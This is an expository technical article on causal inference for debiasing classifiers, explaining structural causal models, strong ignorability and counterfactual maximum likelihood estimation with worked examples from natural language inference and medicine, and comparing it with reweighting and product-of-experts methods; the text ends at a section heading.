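# Structural causal models and counterfactual maximum likelihood for classifiers that ignore spurious correlations

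## Shortcuts in classifiers and the causal terms needed to describe them

A classifier is a program that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to an input, usually after training on labelled examples. A spurious correlation, or shortcut, is a link between a feature of the input and the label that holds in those examples but not where people later use the classifier. *Counterfactual Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Training Deep Networks* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails, contradicts or is neutral to another, the hypothesis. According to the premise, regular television viewing starts between the ages of two and three, and "consuming" starts at about ten. The hypothesis is "TV viewing and consumption both begin at about the same time." The premise contradicts the hypothesis,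 but a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, labelled the pair an entailment.

Wang and colleagues attribute the error to background knowledge. They think the model accepted the hypothesis as true on general grounds, as most people would, instead of comparing the two sentences. A single error cannot establish this, and the premise is garbled enough to trouble a human reader. The general pattern has better support. Earlier researchers they cite trained a model on hypotheses alone, and it still did clearly better than always guessing the most common label, so it must have learned something other than inference from a premise.

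### Why ordinary training picks up shortcuts

X denotes the context (here the premise), T the label, and Y what is produced given both (here the hypothesis). A classifier with adjustable parameters θ gives each label a probability p_θ(T | X, Y). Maximum likelihood training adjusts θ to make the training labels as probable as possible, in practice by minimising the average of −log p_θ(t | x, y) over the training examples.

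If three labels are equally common, a model that ignores both sentences and gives each label a probability of one third has a loss of log 3, about 1.10, per example. Suppose that among hypotheses that agree with common knowledge, half are entailments and the other two labels have a quarter each. A model that has learned only this fact has an average loss of about 1.04 on those examples. Training favors even this small reduction because the loss doesn't measure whether a pattern holds in other text. The shortcut stops reducing the loss only once the model can determine the label with certainty from the logical relation, which is much harder to learn.

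### A causal model with three variables

To decide which correlations a classifier should do without, one needs an account of how the data arose, and the data do not contain it. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, makes the point with symptoms and diseases: nothing in their joint distribution shows whether curing the symptom would cure the disease. A structural causal model (SCM) supplies the missing account. It is a set of equations, each giving one variable as a function of its direct causes and independent noise. For X, T and Y the equations are:

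- X = f_X(U_X)
- T = f_T(X, U_T)
- Y = f_Y(X, T, U_Y)

The functions can take any form, and the noise terms U represent what the model leaves unexplained. Each equation is an assignment in which the right side determines the left, so rearranging the third to express T in terms of Y would not make Y a cause of T. Independence of the noise terms rules out a shared source of U_T and U_Y, which would be a hidden common cause of T and Y. Authors differ on whether independence belongs to the definition. Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker (2020), in *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*, include it, whereas Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, treat it as an extra assumption. Here it is part of the definition.

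In a medical example, which Wang and colleagues also use, X is a patient, T is surgery or a drug, and Y is blood pressure afterwards. The causal roles are less obvious for text, because an NLI classifier predicts T from Y. They depend on how people made the datasets. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) describes how MultiNLI, a corpus of 433,000 sentence pairs, was made. A crowd worker read a line of existing text and wrote three sentences about it: one definitely correct, one that might be correct and one definitely incorrect. The worker wrote each hypothesis to fit a label chosen beforehand, so the label T is a cause of the hypothesis Y.

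Drawn as a graph with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, the three equations give X → T, X → Y and T → Y. The method depends on the difference between this graph and a second one, X → Y ← T, which lacks the arrow from X to T.

With the arrow X → T, X is a confounder of T and Y, a common cause that makes two variables correlated even when neither causes the other. In the medical example, younger patients tend to get surgery and older ones the drug. If younger patients would have lower blood pressure under either treatment, surgery will look effective even when it has no effect.

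An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside and so cuts the influence of its usual causes. To intervene on T, written do(T = t) in Pearl's notation, one replaces the equation T = f_T(X, U_T) with T = t and leaves the other two equations unchanged. Solving the altered equations for Y gives the potential outcome Y_t = f_Y(X, t, U_Y), the value Y would take if the label were set to t. A patient has one potential outcome for surgery and another for the drug, but doctors only ever see one of them. For this reason, *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies* (Rosenbaum and Rubin, 1983) describes the estimation of causal effects as a missing-data problem. MultiNLI is unusual because the same worker wrote a hypothesis under every label for the same premise, so the corpus records a sample of all three potential outcomes.

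Leaving the other equations unchanged is an assumption. Wang, Richardson and Robins note that giving a treatment may change how patients behave or report results, which would change f_Y. The same problem would arise in text data if workers wrote differently for a label they were assigned than for one they chose.

### The two distributions

The observational distribution is the one the training data came from. With the arrow from X to T it factorises as

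p^O(x, t, y) = p(x) · p(t | x) · p(y | x, t).

The interventional distribution keeps p(x) and p(y | x, t) but assigns T at random among the m possible labels:

p^I(x, t, y) = p(x) · (1/m) · p(y | x, t).

This is the distribution a randomised controlled trial would produce, and it corresponds to the graph without the arrow. For a classifier, Bayes' rule gives p(t | x, y) proportional to p(y | x, t) · p(t | x), where p(y | x, t) measures how well the hypothesis fits the label, given the premise, and p(t | x) measures how well the premise alone predicts the label. Random assignment makes p(t | x) constant.

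Suppose there are two labels, and workers are twice as likely to write a particular hypothesis for a given premise when asked for a contradiction as when asked for an entailment. If nine in ten training examples with that sort of premise are entailments, the correct answer under the observational distribution is entailment, with probability 9/11, or about 82 per cent. Under the interventional distribution, the probability of entailment falls to one third. Each answer is right for a different population, and the interventional one is safer for someone who does not expect the nine-in-ten pattern to last.

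Random assignment removes only the link from X to T. Suppose workers who must write something "definitely correct" tend to write sentences that sound plausible even without the premise. That habit is part of p(y | x, t), which the two distributions share, so a classifier can exploit it under either. The television error seems at least as likely to come from this kind of shortcut as from one that runs through the premise.

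The NLI case has a further difficulty. Every MultiNLI premise received one hypothesis per label, so p(t | x) in the raw corpus is already one third and there is no arrow from X to T. Wang and colleagues draw the arrow as a possibility, and remark only that the labels in their training data are "pretty balanced" overall, which is weaker than balance for each premise. If the premises in such a corpus do predict the labels, a later step must have introduced the link, such as discarding some of the pairs.

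### Strong ignorability

The training data follow the observational distribution and the target is the interventional one. The assumption that connects them is strong ignorability:

(Y_1, …, Y_m) ⊥ T | X, and 0 < p(T = t | X = x) < 1 for every t and x.

The sign ⊥ means "is independent of". The independence statement is called unconfoundedness. It means that, given X, the label carries no information about any of the potential outcomes, so no hidden common cause remains. The inequality is called overlap, or positivity, and means that every label has some chance of occurring at every value of X. Under both assumptions, one can estimate the distribution of Y_t from the observed examples with label t.

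Under unconfoundedness, among patients with the same X, those who would do well on a drug are no more likely to get it than the others. T can still affect Y, as it does when the drug works. In the three-equation model, unconfoundedness follows from the independent noise. When X is fixed at x, T varies only through U_T and each Y_t only through U_Y, and U_T and U_Y are independent. Overlap does not follow, because f_T could give the same label every time at some value of x.

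A properly run randomised drug trial satisfies both unconfoundedness and overlap by design. Rosenbaum and Rubin observe that in such a trial X includes every covariate that the researchers used to assign treatment and that might be related to the response, and that every unit has a chance of receiving each treatment. Hospital records don't guarantee either condition. A doctor may notice that some patients are frail and prescribe them the drug without recording their frailty, which breaks unconfoundedness. If a hospital never operates on anyone over 85, overlap fails and its records contain no surgical outcomes for that age group.

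For labelled text, the equivalent of the doctor is often the person who wrote or labelled the examples. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that annotators may have biased habits, and that this confounder is unobserved in datasets that do not record the annotator. This is a problem when annotators differ in both their style and the labels they produce. If one annotator writes tersely and writes mostly contradictions, terseness will predict contradiction even though the two are otherwise unrelated. MultiNLI is less vulnerable to this than their remark suggests. Williams and colleagues had no identifying information about its 387 annotators, but the form had a text field for each of the three labels, so an annotator's habits could shape Y while having little influence on T. The same design also ensures overlap in the raw corpus.

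Text that people wrote for their own purposes is more prone to unmeasured confounding. In a collection of product reviews, let X be the product, T the star rating and Y the review. Reviewers with a sour temperament give lower ratings and write harsher reviews, but the data do not record temperament. Overlap may also fail, because some products never get one star.

Counting the labels for each premise gives a rough check on overlap, though a premise that appears only once will have only one label, whatever the underlying probabilities. Unconfoundedness has no comparable check because it concerns potential outcomes that nobody observed. According to Pearl, statistical methods alone can neither detect nor correct confounding bias, so researchers have to justify the assumption from knowledge of how the data were produced.

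### Where the terms come from

Jerzy Neyman introduced potential outcomes in 1923 in his work on randomised experiments, and Donald Rubin extended them to observational studies in 1974. The present definition of strong ignorability, which requires both independence and overlap, dates from Rosenbaum and Rubin's 1983 article. Their 1981 technical report, an earlier version with the same title, required only independence.

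The graphs have a separate origin. The geneticist Sewall Wright combined equations with arrow diagrams in 1921 because an equation alone does not show which side is the cause. Economists, beginning with Trygve Haavelmo in 1943, developed the idea of representing an intervention by changing an equation. *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) turned diagrams into a formal tool for deciding whether a set of assumptions is enough to identify a causal effect from nonexperimental data, and Pearl's later overview dates the basic elements of the SCM to that article. Pearl has also complained that hardly anyone can judge an ignorability statement directly, since it concerns the independence of quantities that nobody observes. A graph makes this easier because someone who knows the dataset can at least try to work out what else could influence both the label and the wording.

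Counterfactual maximum likelihood uses the word "counterfactual" more loosely than Pearl does. Pawlowski and colleagues follow Pearl in separating association, intervention and counterfactuals, where a counterfactual concerns one particular case and holds its noise fixed at the value it actually had. Wang, Richardson and Robins repeat an example in which a player who would win 10,000 dollars for calling a coin flip correctly calls heads and loses. Intervening to call tails instead of heads gains nothing on average, although calling tails on that particular flip would have won the 10,000 dollars, which is the counterfactual. Wang and colleagues use "counterfactual example" to mean a new draw of Y from p(Y_t | X = x), for a label t other than the one on record, so they are working at the level of intervention. This is easier because strict counterfactuals depend on how the potential outcomes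 vary together, which even a randomised trial cannot reveal.

Other researchers have tried to remove shortcuts by gathering data from several environments in which the shortcut varies, or by paying people to rewrite examples so that the label changes. Wang and colleagues consider the environments usually unrealistic to construct and the rewriting expensive, so they wanted a method that needs only one ordinary dataset. Counterfactual maximum likelihood estimation (CMLE) trains a model to maximise likelihood under the interventional distribution instead of the observational one, so that predicting T from X alone does not help. Because the training data do not come from the interventional distribution, CMLE assumes strong ignorability, uses the observational data to estimate upper bounds on the interventional loss, and minimises those bounds.

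## Theory: what strong ignorability lets the training data reveal

The interventional distribution is p(x) · (1/m) · p(y | x, t). The training data give p(x), and the intervention sets the probability of each label to 1/m. The last factor must equal p(Y_t = y | X = x), the distribution of Y for context x if label t were assigned at random. The training data give p(Y = y | X = x, T = t), the distribution among cases that received label t without random assignment. Under strong ignorability these two distributions are equal, so the training data also give the last factor.

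### The identification proof

Take any label t and any context x that occurs in the data.

1. Overlap: because p(T = t | X = x) > 0, the conditional distribution p(Y = y | X = x, T = t) exists, and a large enough sample will contain cases from which to estimate it.
2. Unconfoundedness: given X, the label carries no information about Y_t, so p(Y_t = y | X = x) = p(Y_t = y | X = x, T = t).
3. Consistency: among cases with T = t the observed Y is Y_t, so p(Y_t = y | X = x, T = t) = p(Y = y | X = x, T = t).

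Combining steps 2 and 3 gives p(Y_t = y | X = x) = p(Y = y | X = x, T = t). The left side is identifiable, meaning that the assumptions let us compute it from the distribution of the observed data.

Consistency, which is separate from strong ignorability, holds automatically in the three-equation model, since substituting T = t into Y = f_Y(X, T, U_Y) gives the definition of Y_t. Authors who start from potential outcomes have to assume it. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Wu and Wang, 2026) bases it on two conditions: a treatment has only one version, and one individual's treatment does not affect another's outcome. Crowd-written text can violate both. Two workers may understand "might be correct" differently, which creates two versions of one label. A worker who writes three hypotheses for the same premise may avoid reusing a phrase, so the wording of the contradiction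 depends on what the worker wrote for the entailment.

Step 2 only requires T to be independent of each potential outcome separately, whereas unconfoundedness requires T to be independent of all of them jointly. Let Y_1 and Y_2 be two fair coin flips, and let T be 1 if they match and 2 if they don't. T is independent of each flip, although the two together determine it, and the proof still works. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) treats the difference as technical because both versions hold in most reasonable statistical models.

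In the medical example, suppose half the patients are young, and doctors operate on 90 per cent of the young and 10 per cent of the old. Suppose also that 80 per cent of young patients and 40 per cent of old ones reach a healthy blood pressure whichever treatment they get. Then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 76 per cent of surgical patients do well, against 44 per cent of those on the drug. Using the identity to weight each age group by its share of the population gives 60 per cent for both treatments, which is what a randomised trial would find. Both calculations use the same p(y | x, t), but the naive one averages it over a different mix of ages for each treatment.

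A well-known test of such adjustments used real data from a job training programme. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference*, LaLonde found in 1986 that many traditional methods, applied to observational data, gave quite different answers from a randomised experiment. In 1999, Dehejia and Wahba re-analysed the data with methods motivated by causal inference and recovered the experimental result well. This is encouraging for one dataset with suitable covariates, but it doesn't show that unconfoundedness holds elsewhere.

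### Predicting Y and predicting T

CMLE has one objective for models that generate Y and another for classifiers that predict T. In the notation used here, Wang and colleagues define them as:

- for Y: E_X [ (1/m) Σ_t E_{Y_t | X} [ −log p_θ(Y_t | X, t) ] ]
- for T: E_X [ (1/m) Σ_t E_{Y_t | X} [ −log p_θ(t | X, Y_t) ] ]

In both cases, one draws a context, picks a label at random and draws Y for that label. The loss is the negative log-probability that the model gives to its target. Switching from ordinary training to CMLE changes the correct answer only when the model predicts T, although the two formulas look alike.

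Consider a model that generates Y. For a single context and label, its expected loss is a constant plus D(x, t), the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true p(y | x, t) to the model's version. This divergence is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Up to constants, then:

- ordinary loss = Σ_x p(x) Σ_t p^O(t | x) · D(x, t)
- CMLE loss = Σ_x p(x) Σ_t (1/m) · D(x, t)

Overlap makes every weight in both sums positive. A model flexible enough to bring every D(x, t) to zero therefore minimises both losses, so with enough data ordinary training already reaches the interventional target. Wang and colleagues state that p(Y_t | X) is the same in both distributions but say little about this consequence. Any advantage CMLE has in predicting Y must come from finite data or the limits of the model.

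Whether the two objectives lead to different predictions can depend on which variables the model can use. With ordinary training, a model of the medical data that cannot use age predicts a success rate of 76 per cent for surgical patients and 44 per cent for the others. Under CMLE, it predicts 60 per cent for both. A model that can use age learns rates of 80 and 40 per cent for the two age groups under either objective.

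Finite data have a similar effect. In a sample of 10,000 patients, about 4,500 are young and had surgery, and only 500 are old and had surgery. A model that estimates each combination of age and treatment separately gets the same answer with any weights. A neural network shares parameters across combinations, so it can fit the 4,500 better by fitting the 500 worse. CMLE counts errors on the two groups equally.

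For a classifier that predicts T, the two distributions have different correct answers, and neither more data nor a larger model closes the gap. Bayes' rule gives:

- p^O(t | x, y) = p(y | x, t) · p^O(t | x) / p^O(y | x)
- p^I(t | x, y) = p(y | x, t) · (1/m) / p^I(y | x)

Dividing the first line by the second and taking logarithms removes p(y | x, t):

log p^O(t | x, y) = log p^I(t | x, y) + log p^O(t | x) + c(x, y).

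The last term, log m + log p^I(y | x) − log p^O(y | x), does not contain t, so it is the same for every label and normalizing the probabilities removes it. An ordinary classifier therefore learns the interventional log-probability plus log p^O(t | x), the observed log-probability of the label given X alone. The correction subtracts this second part.

The algebra holds for any joint distribution with overlap, but interpreting the result causally requires unconfoundedness. If a hidden common cause links T and Y, subtracting log p^O(t | x) still leaves p(y | x, t), but this is no longer the distribution of Y under random assignment.

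### A worked example

Suppose X is a or b with equal probability, and there are two labels, 1 and 2. Label 1 has probability 0.9 when X = a and 0.1 when X = b. Whatever X is, Y is 1 with probability 0.7 under label 1 and 0.3 under label 2.

When X = a and Y = 0, the observational probability of label 1 is

(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79.

With random labels the factors 0.9 and 0.1 both become 0.5, and the answer is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7) = 0.30. The same evidence leads to opposite labels. The four possible inputs give:

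| Input | Probability of label 1, observational | Probability of label 1, interventional |
|---|---|---|
| X = a, Y = 1 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| X = a, Y = 0 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| X = b, Y = 1 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| X = b, Y = 0 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

The ordinary classifier picks label 1 whenever X = a and label 2 whenever X = b. Y moves its probabilities but never changes its choice. The interventional classifier picks label 1 exactly when Y = 1. Their accuracy and average log loss depend on how X and T are related at test time:

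| Link between X and T at test time | Ordinary: accuracy | Ordinary: log loss | Interventional: accuracy | Interventional: log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 90% | 0.29 | 70% | 0.61 |
| None (random labels) | 50% | 1.07 | 70% | 0.61 |
| Reversed | 10% | 1.84 | 70% | 0.61 |

Once the link is gone, the ordinary classifier has a higher log loss than the 0.69 that a model would get by ignoring its input and giving each label a probability of one half. The interventional classifier is stable, but on data like the training data it is 20 points less accurate than the ordinary one. Someone who knew that the link would be reversed could build the reversed link into Bayes' rule and reach 90 per cent accuracy, which is better than either classifier. Without that knowledge, 70 per cent is the best accuracy anyone can guarantee, because no classifier exceeds it when the labels are random.

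The constant 70 per cent comes from a simplification in the example, where Y depends on T alone. If Y also depended on X, accuracy would vary with the link. A weaker guarantee survives. Let q(x, t) be any combination of contexts and labels at test time, with p(y | x, t) unchanged. Compared with giving every label the probability 1/m, the interventional classifier lowers the expected log loss by

Σ q(x, t) · KL( p(y | x, t) ‖ p^I(y | x) ),

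where KL is the same divergence as before. It is never negative, so the classifier never does worse on average than uniform guessing, whatever happens to the link between X and T.

This argument assumes that the classifier sees X. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, study the harder case where the classifier may not see X. Their "nuisance" corresponds to X, such as the grass or snow behind an animal, and they too train for a distribution in which nuisance and label are independent. They prove a similar guarantee for any representation of the input that already contains everything the nuisance could add about the label. The guarantee can fail for representations that don't meet this condition.

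They illustrate the failure with a numeric label, T. The classifier sees T − X and T + X, each with some noise, but not X itself. Suppose X averages k times T. With random labels, k is zero and T − X rises with T. If k exceeds 1 at test time, T − X falls as T rises, which misleads a classifier that relied on it. Adding the two features cancels X and leaves a signal that works for every k. In NLI the classifier reads the premise, so X shouldn't cause this failure. The danger is greater when the input contains only indirect traces of the context.

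### Reweighting the data or subtracting what X predicts

The interventional loss is an average over data that nobody collected, but a weighted average over the training distribution equals it. Give each example the weight 1 / (m · p^O(t | x)). Then, summing over all x, t and y,

Σ p(x) · p^O(t | x) · p(y | x, t) · loss / (m · p^O(t | x)) = Σ p(x) · (1/m) · p(y | x, t) · loss.

Overlap keeps the denominator above zero. In the worked example, the common combination, X = a with label 1, gets a weight of 1/1.8, about 0.56, and the rare combination, X = a with label 2, gets a weight of 5. Weighting the rare combination nine times as heavily offsets the common one being nine times as frequent, which removes the link between X and T.

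Wang and colleagues describe the CMLE objective as infeasible to learn directly and use upper bounds instead. "Infeasible" is too strong, since strong ignorability guarantees that the weighted loss has the right expectation. Learning it directly is still hard in practice, because one has to estimate p^O(t | x), which takes a separate model when X is a sentence or an image, and because large weights on rare examples make the result noisy.

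Other researchers have used nearly the same weights. Puli and colleagues weight each example by p(t) / p^O(t | x), which makes the label independent of X but keeps the overall label frequencies of the training data. When the labels are equally common, this is the CMLE weight. *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective* (2024) interprets a debiasing loss for classifiers as inverse probability weighting, as this technique is known in causal inference, and also assumes unconfoundedness and positivity. However, in its causal model the treatment is a hidden attribute that defines the class, and the label is the outcome.

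One can also correct the classifier without changing the data. The simplest way is to train an ordinary classifier on X and Y and another on X alone, subtract the second's log-probabilities from the first's, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. For X = a and Y = 0, the first classifier's odds of label 1 are 0.27 to 0.07. Dividing them by the nine-to-one odds from X alone gives 0.03 to 0.07, or a probability of 0.30, as before.

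This works only if the ordinary classifier's probabilities are accurate. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) stresses this for a related problem, where some classes are rare overall and the correction divides by p(t) instead of p(t | x). Suppose an overconfident network gives label 1 a probability of 0.95 when the correct probability is 0.79. Dividing its odds of 19 to 1 by nine leaves about 2.1 to 1, or a "corrected" probability of 0.68. The network's accuracy on the training distribution would not reveal the error, since 0.95 and 0.79 lead to the same label there.

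Building the correction into training avoids the separate subtraction. The X-only model's log-probabilities are added to the main model's output when computing the loss and left out at test time. In *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) do this with the logarithm of p(t, x), the joint frequency of a label and a spurious attribute such as an image's background. Since p(t, x) = p(t | x) · p(x), and p(x) is the same for every label, adding log p(t, x) has the same effect as adding log p(t | x). They prove that the method maximises average accuracy over all combinations of label and attribute, provided that each input has exactly one attribute value. The dataset need not record the attribute, because they estimate it with a second network deliberately trained to rely on the shortcut. The quality of the correction therefore depends on how accurate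 those estimates are.

Reweighting and subtraction have the same optimum when data and capacity are unlimited, but they can train a real network differently. A large network can fit every training example almost perfectly, and multiplying a loss near zero by five has little effect. Liu and colleagues argue that weighting mainly corrects the tendency of networks to learn the easy shortcut first. Their loss also requires a wider margin on rare combinations, so the correct label's score must exceed the others by more.

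For their NLI classifier, Wang and colleagues instead train a hypothesis generator, use it to write a hypothesis for each label that an example lacks, and train the classifier on the enlarged dataset in the ordinary way. With a perfect generator, every premise would have each label equally often, so p(t | x) would be 1/m and ordinary training would have the interventional target. Puli and colleagues have a similar generative variant. Generating examples avoids dividing by small probabilities, but the generator's mistakes become part of the p(y | x, t) from which the classifier learns.

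### The link to product-of-experts debiasing

Researchers studying dataset bias reached almost the same correction without a causal model. In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) first train a bias-only model that uses only the features they distrust. They then hold that model fixed and train the main model with it in a product of experts, which multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label and rescales the results. At test time they use the main model alone.

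Suppose the bias-only model takes X as input and has learned p^O(t | x) exactly, while the main model takes both X and Y. Training pushes the product of the two models towards p^O(t | x, y). The main model must then be proportional to p^O(t | x, y) / p^O(t | x), which gives p^I(t | x, y) by the Bayes-rule identity. Under these conditions, a product of experts performs CMLE exactly for classifiers.

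Clark and colleagues instead justify their method by assuming that the biased features are independent of the rest of the input given the label. This lets the main model act as a classifier that never sees the biased features. They admit that the assumption is often too strong. CMLE does not need it, because its target may still use X to interpret Y. An NLI model has to do this, since whether a hypothesis follows depends on the premise.

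One of their synthetic tests shows what happens when the bias-only model's input is incomplete. They put a token at the start of each MultiNLI hypothesis and an indicator at the end. In 80 per cent of the training examples, the indicator was "0" and the token matched the label nine times in ten. In the rest, the indicator was "1" and the token was random. The bias-only model received only the token, which matched the label in about 79 per cent of all training examples. On examples with a "1", the main model gave the label matching the token an average probability of 22.5 per cent, instead of the 33 per cent an unbiased model would give.

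The identity explains the direction of the error. The main model had both the token and the indicator, so the correction should have divided out the label's probability given both. Dividing by the token's overall reliability over-corrects wherever the token is less reliable than average. To address this, Clark and colleagues learned a weight on the bias-only model for each example, which brought the figure to 34.5 per cent. They also observed that this remedy can fail, because the main model can learn the bias itself and set the weight to zero.

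As a baseline, they weighted each example by 1 − b, where b is the probability that the bias-only model gives to the correct label. With two labels, this has the same target as the CMLE weight, because common examples (0.9 × 0.1) and rare ones (0.1 × 0.9) get equal total weight, but with three labels it generally does not. In another of their synthetic datasets, the token matched the label only 3 per cent of the time, so it indicated which label was probably wrong. The baseline performed poorly there, with weights of about 0.5 for most examples and 0.97 for the rare matches. The CMLE weights would be about 0.7 and 11.

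Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, train the two experts together instead of in stages. They explain the effect through the gradient, since the update for the correct label is proportional to one minus the probability that the product of the experts gives it. An example therefore doesn't change the main model when the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of 1, and training proceeds as usual when the bias-only model gives all labels equal probability. In the worked example, if the main model initially gives the labels equal probability, the factors at X = a are 0.1 for label 1 and 0.9 for label 2, the same one-to-nine ratio as the CMLE weights.

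They also propose a loss that weights examples by (1 − b)². With an exact X-only model, this would overcorrect in the worked example. The weighted frequencies at X = a become 0.9 × 0.01 for label 1 and 0.1 × 0.81 for label 2, a ratio of one to nine, so the classifier would learn the reverse link and score 10 per cent on the original distribution. The squared weight may still help in practice, but it does not make the weighted data match the interventional distribution.

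The larger difference is in which shortcut to remove. For SNLI and MultiNLI, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues give the bias-only model the hypothesis (Y) but not the premise (X). They are concerned about words such as "nobody" and "not", which crowd workers often use when writing contradictions. CMLE does not correct for that habit, because it is part of p(y | x, t). Dividing by p(t | y) reduces it, but can also discard legitimate evidence. In the worked example, all the legitimate evidence is in Y, so a Y-only expert would leave the main model with p^O(t | x), which is the shortcut, and with accuracies of 90, 50 and 10 per cent.

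Hypothesis-only debiasing is still in use. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) applies it to the full SNLI dataset. Its implementation uses the hypothesis-only model's confidence to set each example's weight, so it is closer to reweighting than to a product of experts.

### Why the target is interventional

Despite its name, CMLE works at the level of intervention. By Wu and Wang's test, a quantity is interventional if it depends only on the separate distribution of each potential outcome, and counterfactual otherwise. Both CMLE objectives are interventional because they are sums in which each term involves a single Y_t.

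In the worked example, Y_1 equals 1 with probability 0.7 and Y_2 equals 1 with probability 0.3. For a case with label 1 and Y = 1, the probability that Y would have been 0 under label 2 could be anything from 57 to 100 per cent, depending on how Y_1 and Y_2 vary together. The CMLE losses and the best classifier are the same across that range.

Papers differ on where the interventional level ends and the counterfactual level begins. Wang and colleagues' derivation uses an "expected counterfactual loss", the loss for label t averaged over contexts whose recorded label was something else. In Pearl's notation, which *3 layer causal hierarchy* sets out, an expression that combines an outcome under one treatment with the observation of a different treatment belongs to the counterfactual level. Wu and Wang classify a closely related quantity, the average effect of a treatment on those who received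 it, as interventional, because it depends only on separate distributions within that group. The data identify this effect under strong ignorability, and Wu and Wang add that the choice of convention does not affect whether it can be identified.

Some debiasing methods do use counterfactual quantities. In *Debiasing NLU Models via Causal Intervention and Counterfactual Reasoning*, Tian, Cao and colleagues (2022) adjust for a confounder during training, which is an interventional step. At inference, they treat the bias as a direct effect of the input and keep only the indirect effect. Natural direct and indirect effects are counterfactual in Wu and Wang's classification because they combine outcomes from incompatible interventions. Identifying them requires assumptions beyond ignorability.

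A strict counterfactual for generated text requires controlling the randomness in sampling. A language model can choose each token by adding random noise to the log-probabilities and taking the largest total. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) infers noise that could have produced an observed sentence, then reuses it after an intervention on the model to find how the sentence would have come out. Wang and colleagues' generator also uses Gumbel noise but draws new noise for each hypothesis.

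## Theory: two training objectives built on upper bounds

Wang and colleagues derive their upper bounds for the generator, the model that produces Y from a context and a label. Let ℓ(x, t) be the generator's expected loss for context x and label t, meaning the average of −log p_θ(Y_t | x, t) over the potential outcome Y_t. Without the constant factor 1/m, the CMLE objective for the generator is

E_X [ Σ_t ℓ(X, t) ].

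They derive this sum from the joint likelihood of all m potential outcomes by assuming that the outcomes are independent given X. The sum is a reasonable objective even if that assumption fails, since it depends only on the separate distribution of each Y_t.

The generator's loss can be observed only for the labels that contexts received in the training data, so each bound has to replace the missing losses with something that can be obtained from the data. The first bound leads to Implicit CMLE, which adds a penalty on the representation of X, and the second leads to Explicit CMLE, which generates the missing examples during training.

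### Implicit CMLE: factual and counterfactual loss

For any label t, some contexts received t and the rest received something else. The generator's average losses on the two groups are

- factual loss: F_t = E[ ℓ(X, t) | T = t ]
- counterfactual loss: C_t = E[ ℓ(X, t) | T ≠ t ]

and the objective is a weighted sum of them:

E_X [ Σ_t ℓ(X, t) ] = Σ_t [ p(T = t) · F_t + p(T ≠ t) · C_t ] = Σ_t [ F_t + p(T ≠ t) · (C_t − F_t) ].

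The data give F_t directly. The gap between the two losses is

C_t − F_t = Σ_x ℓ(x, t) · [ p(x | T ≠ t) − p(x | T = t) ].

Both losses average the same function ℓ over different distributions of contexts, which requires unconfoundedness. With a hidden common cause, Y_t could follow one distribution in cases that received t and another in the rest, so a single ℓ would not be correct for both groups.

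To bound the gap without knowing ℓ on the second group, one can ask how far apart the averages of any reasonably smooth function could be. An integral probability metric (IPM) measures this. For distributions p and q and a family G of functions,

IPM_G(p, q) = sup over g in G of | Σ_x g(x) · (p(x) − q(x)) |.

If ℓ divided by some constant B belongs to G, the gap is at most B · IPM_G. Wang and colleagues take G to be the 1-Lipschitz functions, whose values at any two inputs differ by no more than the distance between those inputs. The IPM is then the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn p into q.

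Sentences and images have no natural distance of this kind, so the bound uses distances between representations. Let Φ(x) be the vector that the network computes from x, and let Φ have an inverse. With p_Φ for the distribution of these vectors, Theorem 1 is

E_X [ Σ_t ℓ(X, t) ] ≤ Σ_t [ F_t + p(T ≠ t) · B_Φ · IPM_G( p_Φ(r | T = t), p_Φ(r | T ≠ t) ) ].

The bound can be calculated for the medical example from the previous section. Age is the only context, 90 per cent of surgical patients and 10 per cent of drug patients are young, and a correct model predicts success rates of 80 per cent for the young and 40 per cent for the old under either treatment. Its expected log loss is 0.50 for a young patient and 0.67 for an old one. For surgery, the factual loss is 0.52 and the counterfactual loss is 0.66, a gap of 0.14. If the vectors for young and old lie a distance d apart, 80 per cent of the probability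 mass has to move that far, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.8d. The loss changes by 0.17 over the distance d, so B_Φ is 0.17/d. The product of the two is 0.14, which equals the gap, so the bound is exact for surgery. It is loose for the drug, because it adds 0.14 to the factual loss when the counterfactual loss is actually lower.

### What CMLE takes from treatment-effect estimation

The argument comes from Shalit, Johansson and Sontag (2016), in *Estimating individual treatment effect*, who wanted to predict how much better or worse one person would do under one of two treatments. Their key lemma bounds the counterfactual loss for both treatments together:

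C ≤ p(T = 2) · F_1 + p(T = 1) · F_2 + B_Φ · IPM_G.

Adding the ordinary factual loss, p(T = 1) · F_1 + p(T = 2) · F_2, to both sides gives F_1 + F_2 + B_Φ · IPM_G on the right. This is Theorem 1 with m = 2, so the new part of the theorem is the extension to more than two labels, which compares each label's contexts with the pooled contexts of all the other labels.

Shalit and colleagues predict a number and go on from their lemma to bound the error in the treatment effect, which they do for squared loss. CMLE uses only the lemma, which holds for other losses too, and applies it to the log loss of a text generator. Shalit and colleagues also give each treatment its own output network, because a treatment indicator fed in beside a high-dimensional representation may lose its influence during training. Wang and colleagues use a single network and supply the label as one special token before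 the decoder's input, so the label may lose influence in the same way.

### The loss and the mini-batch algorithm

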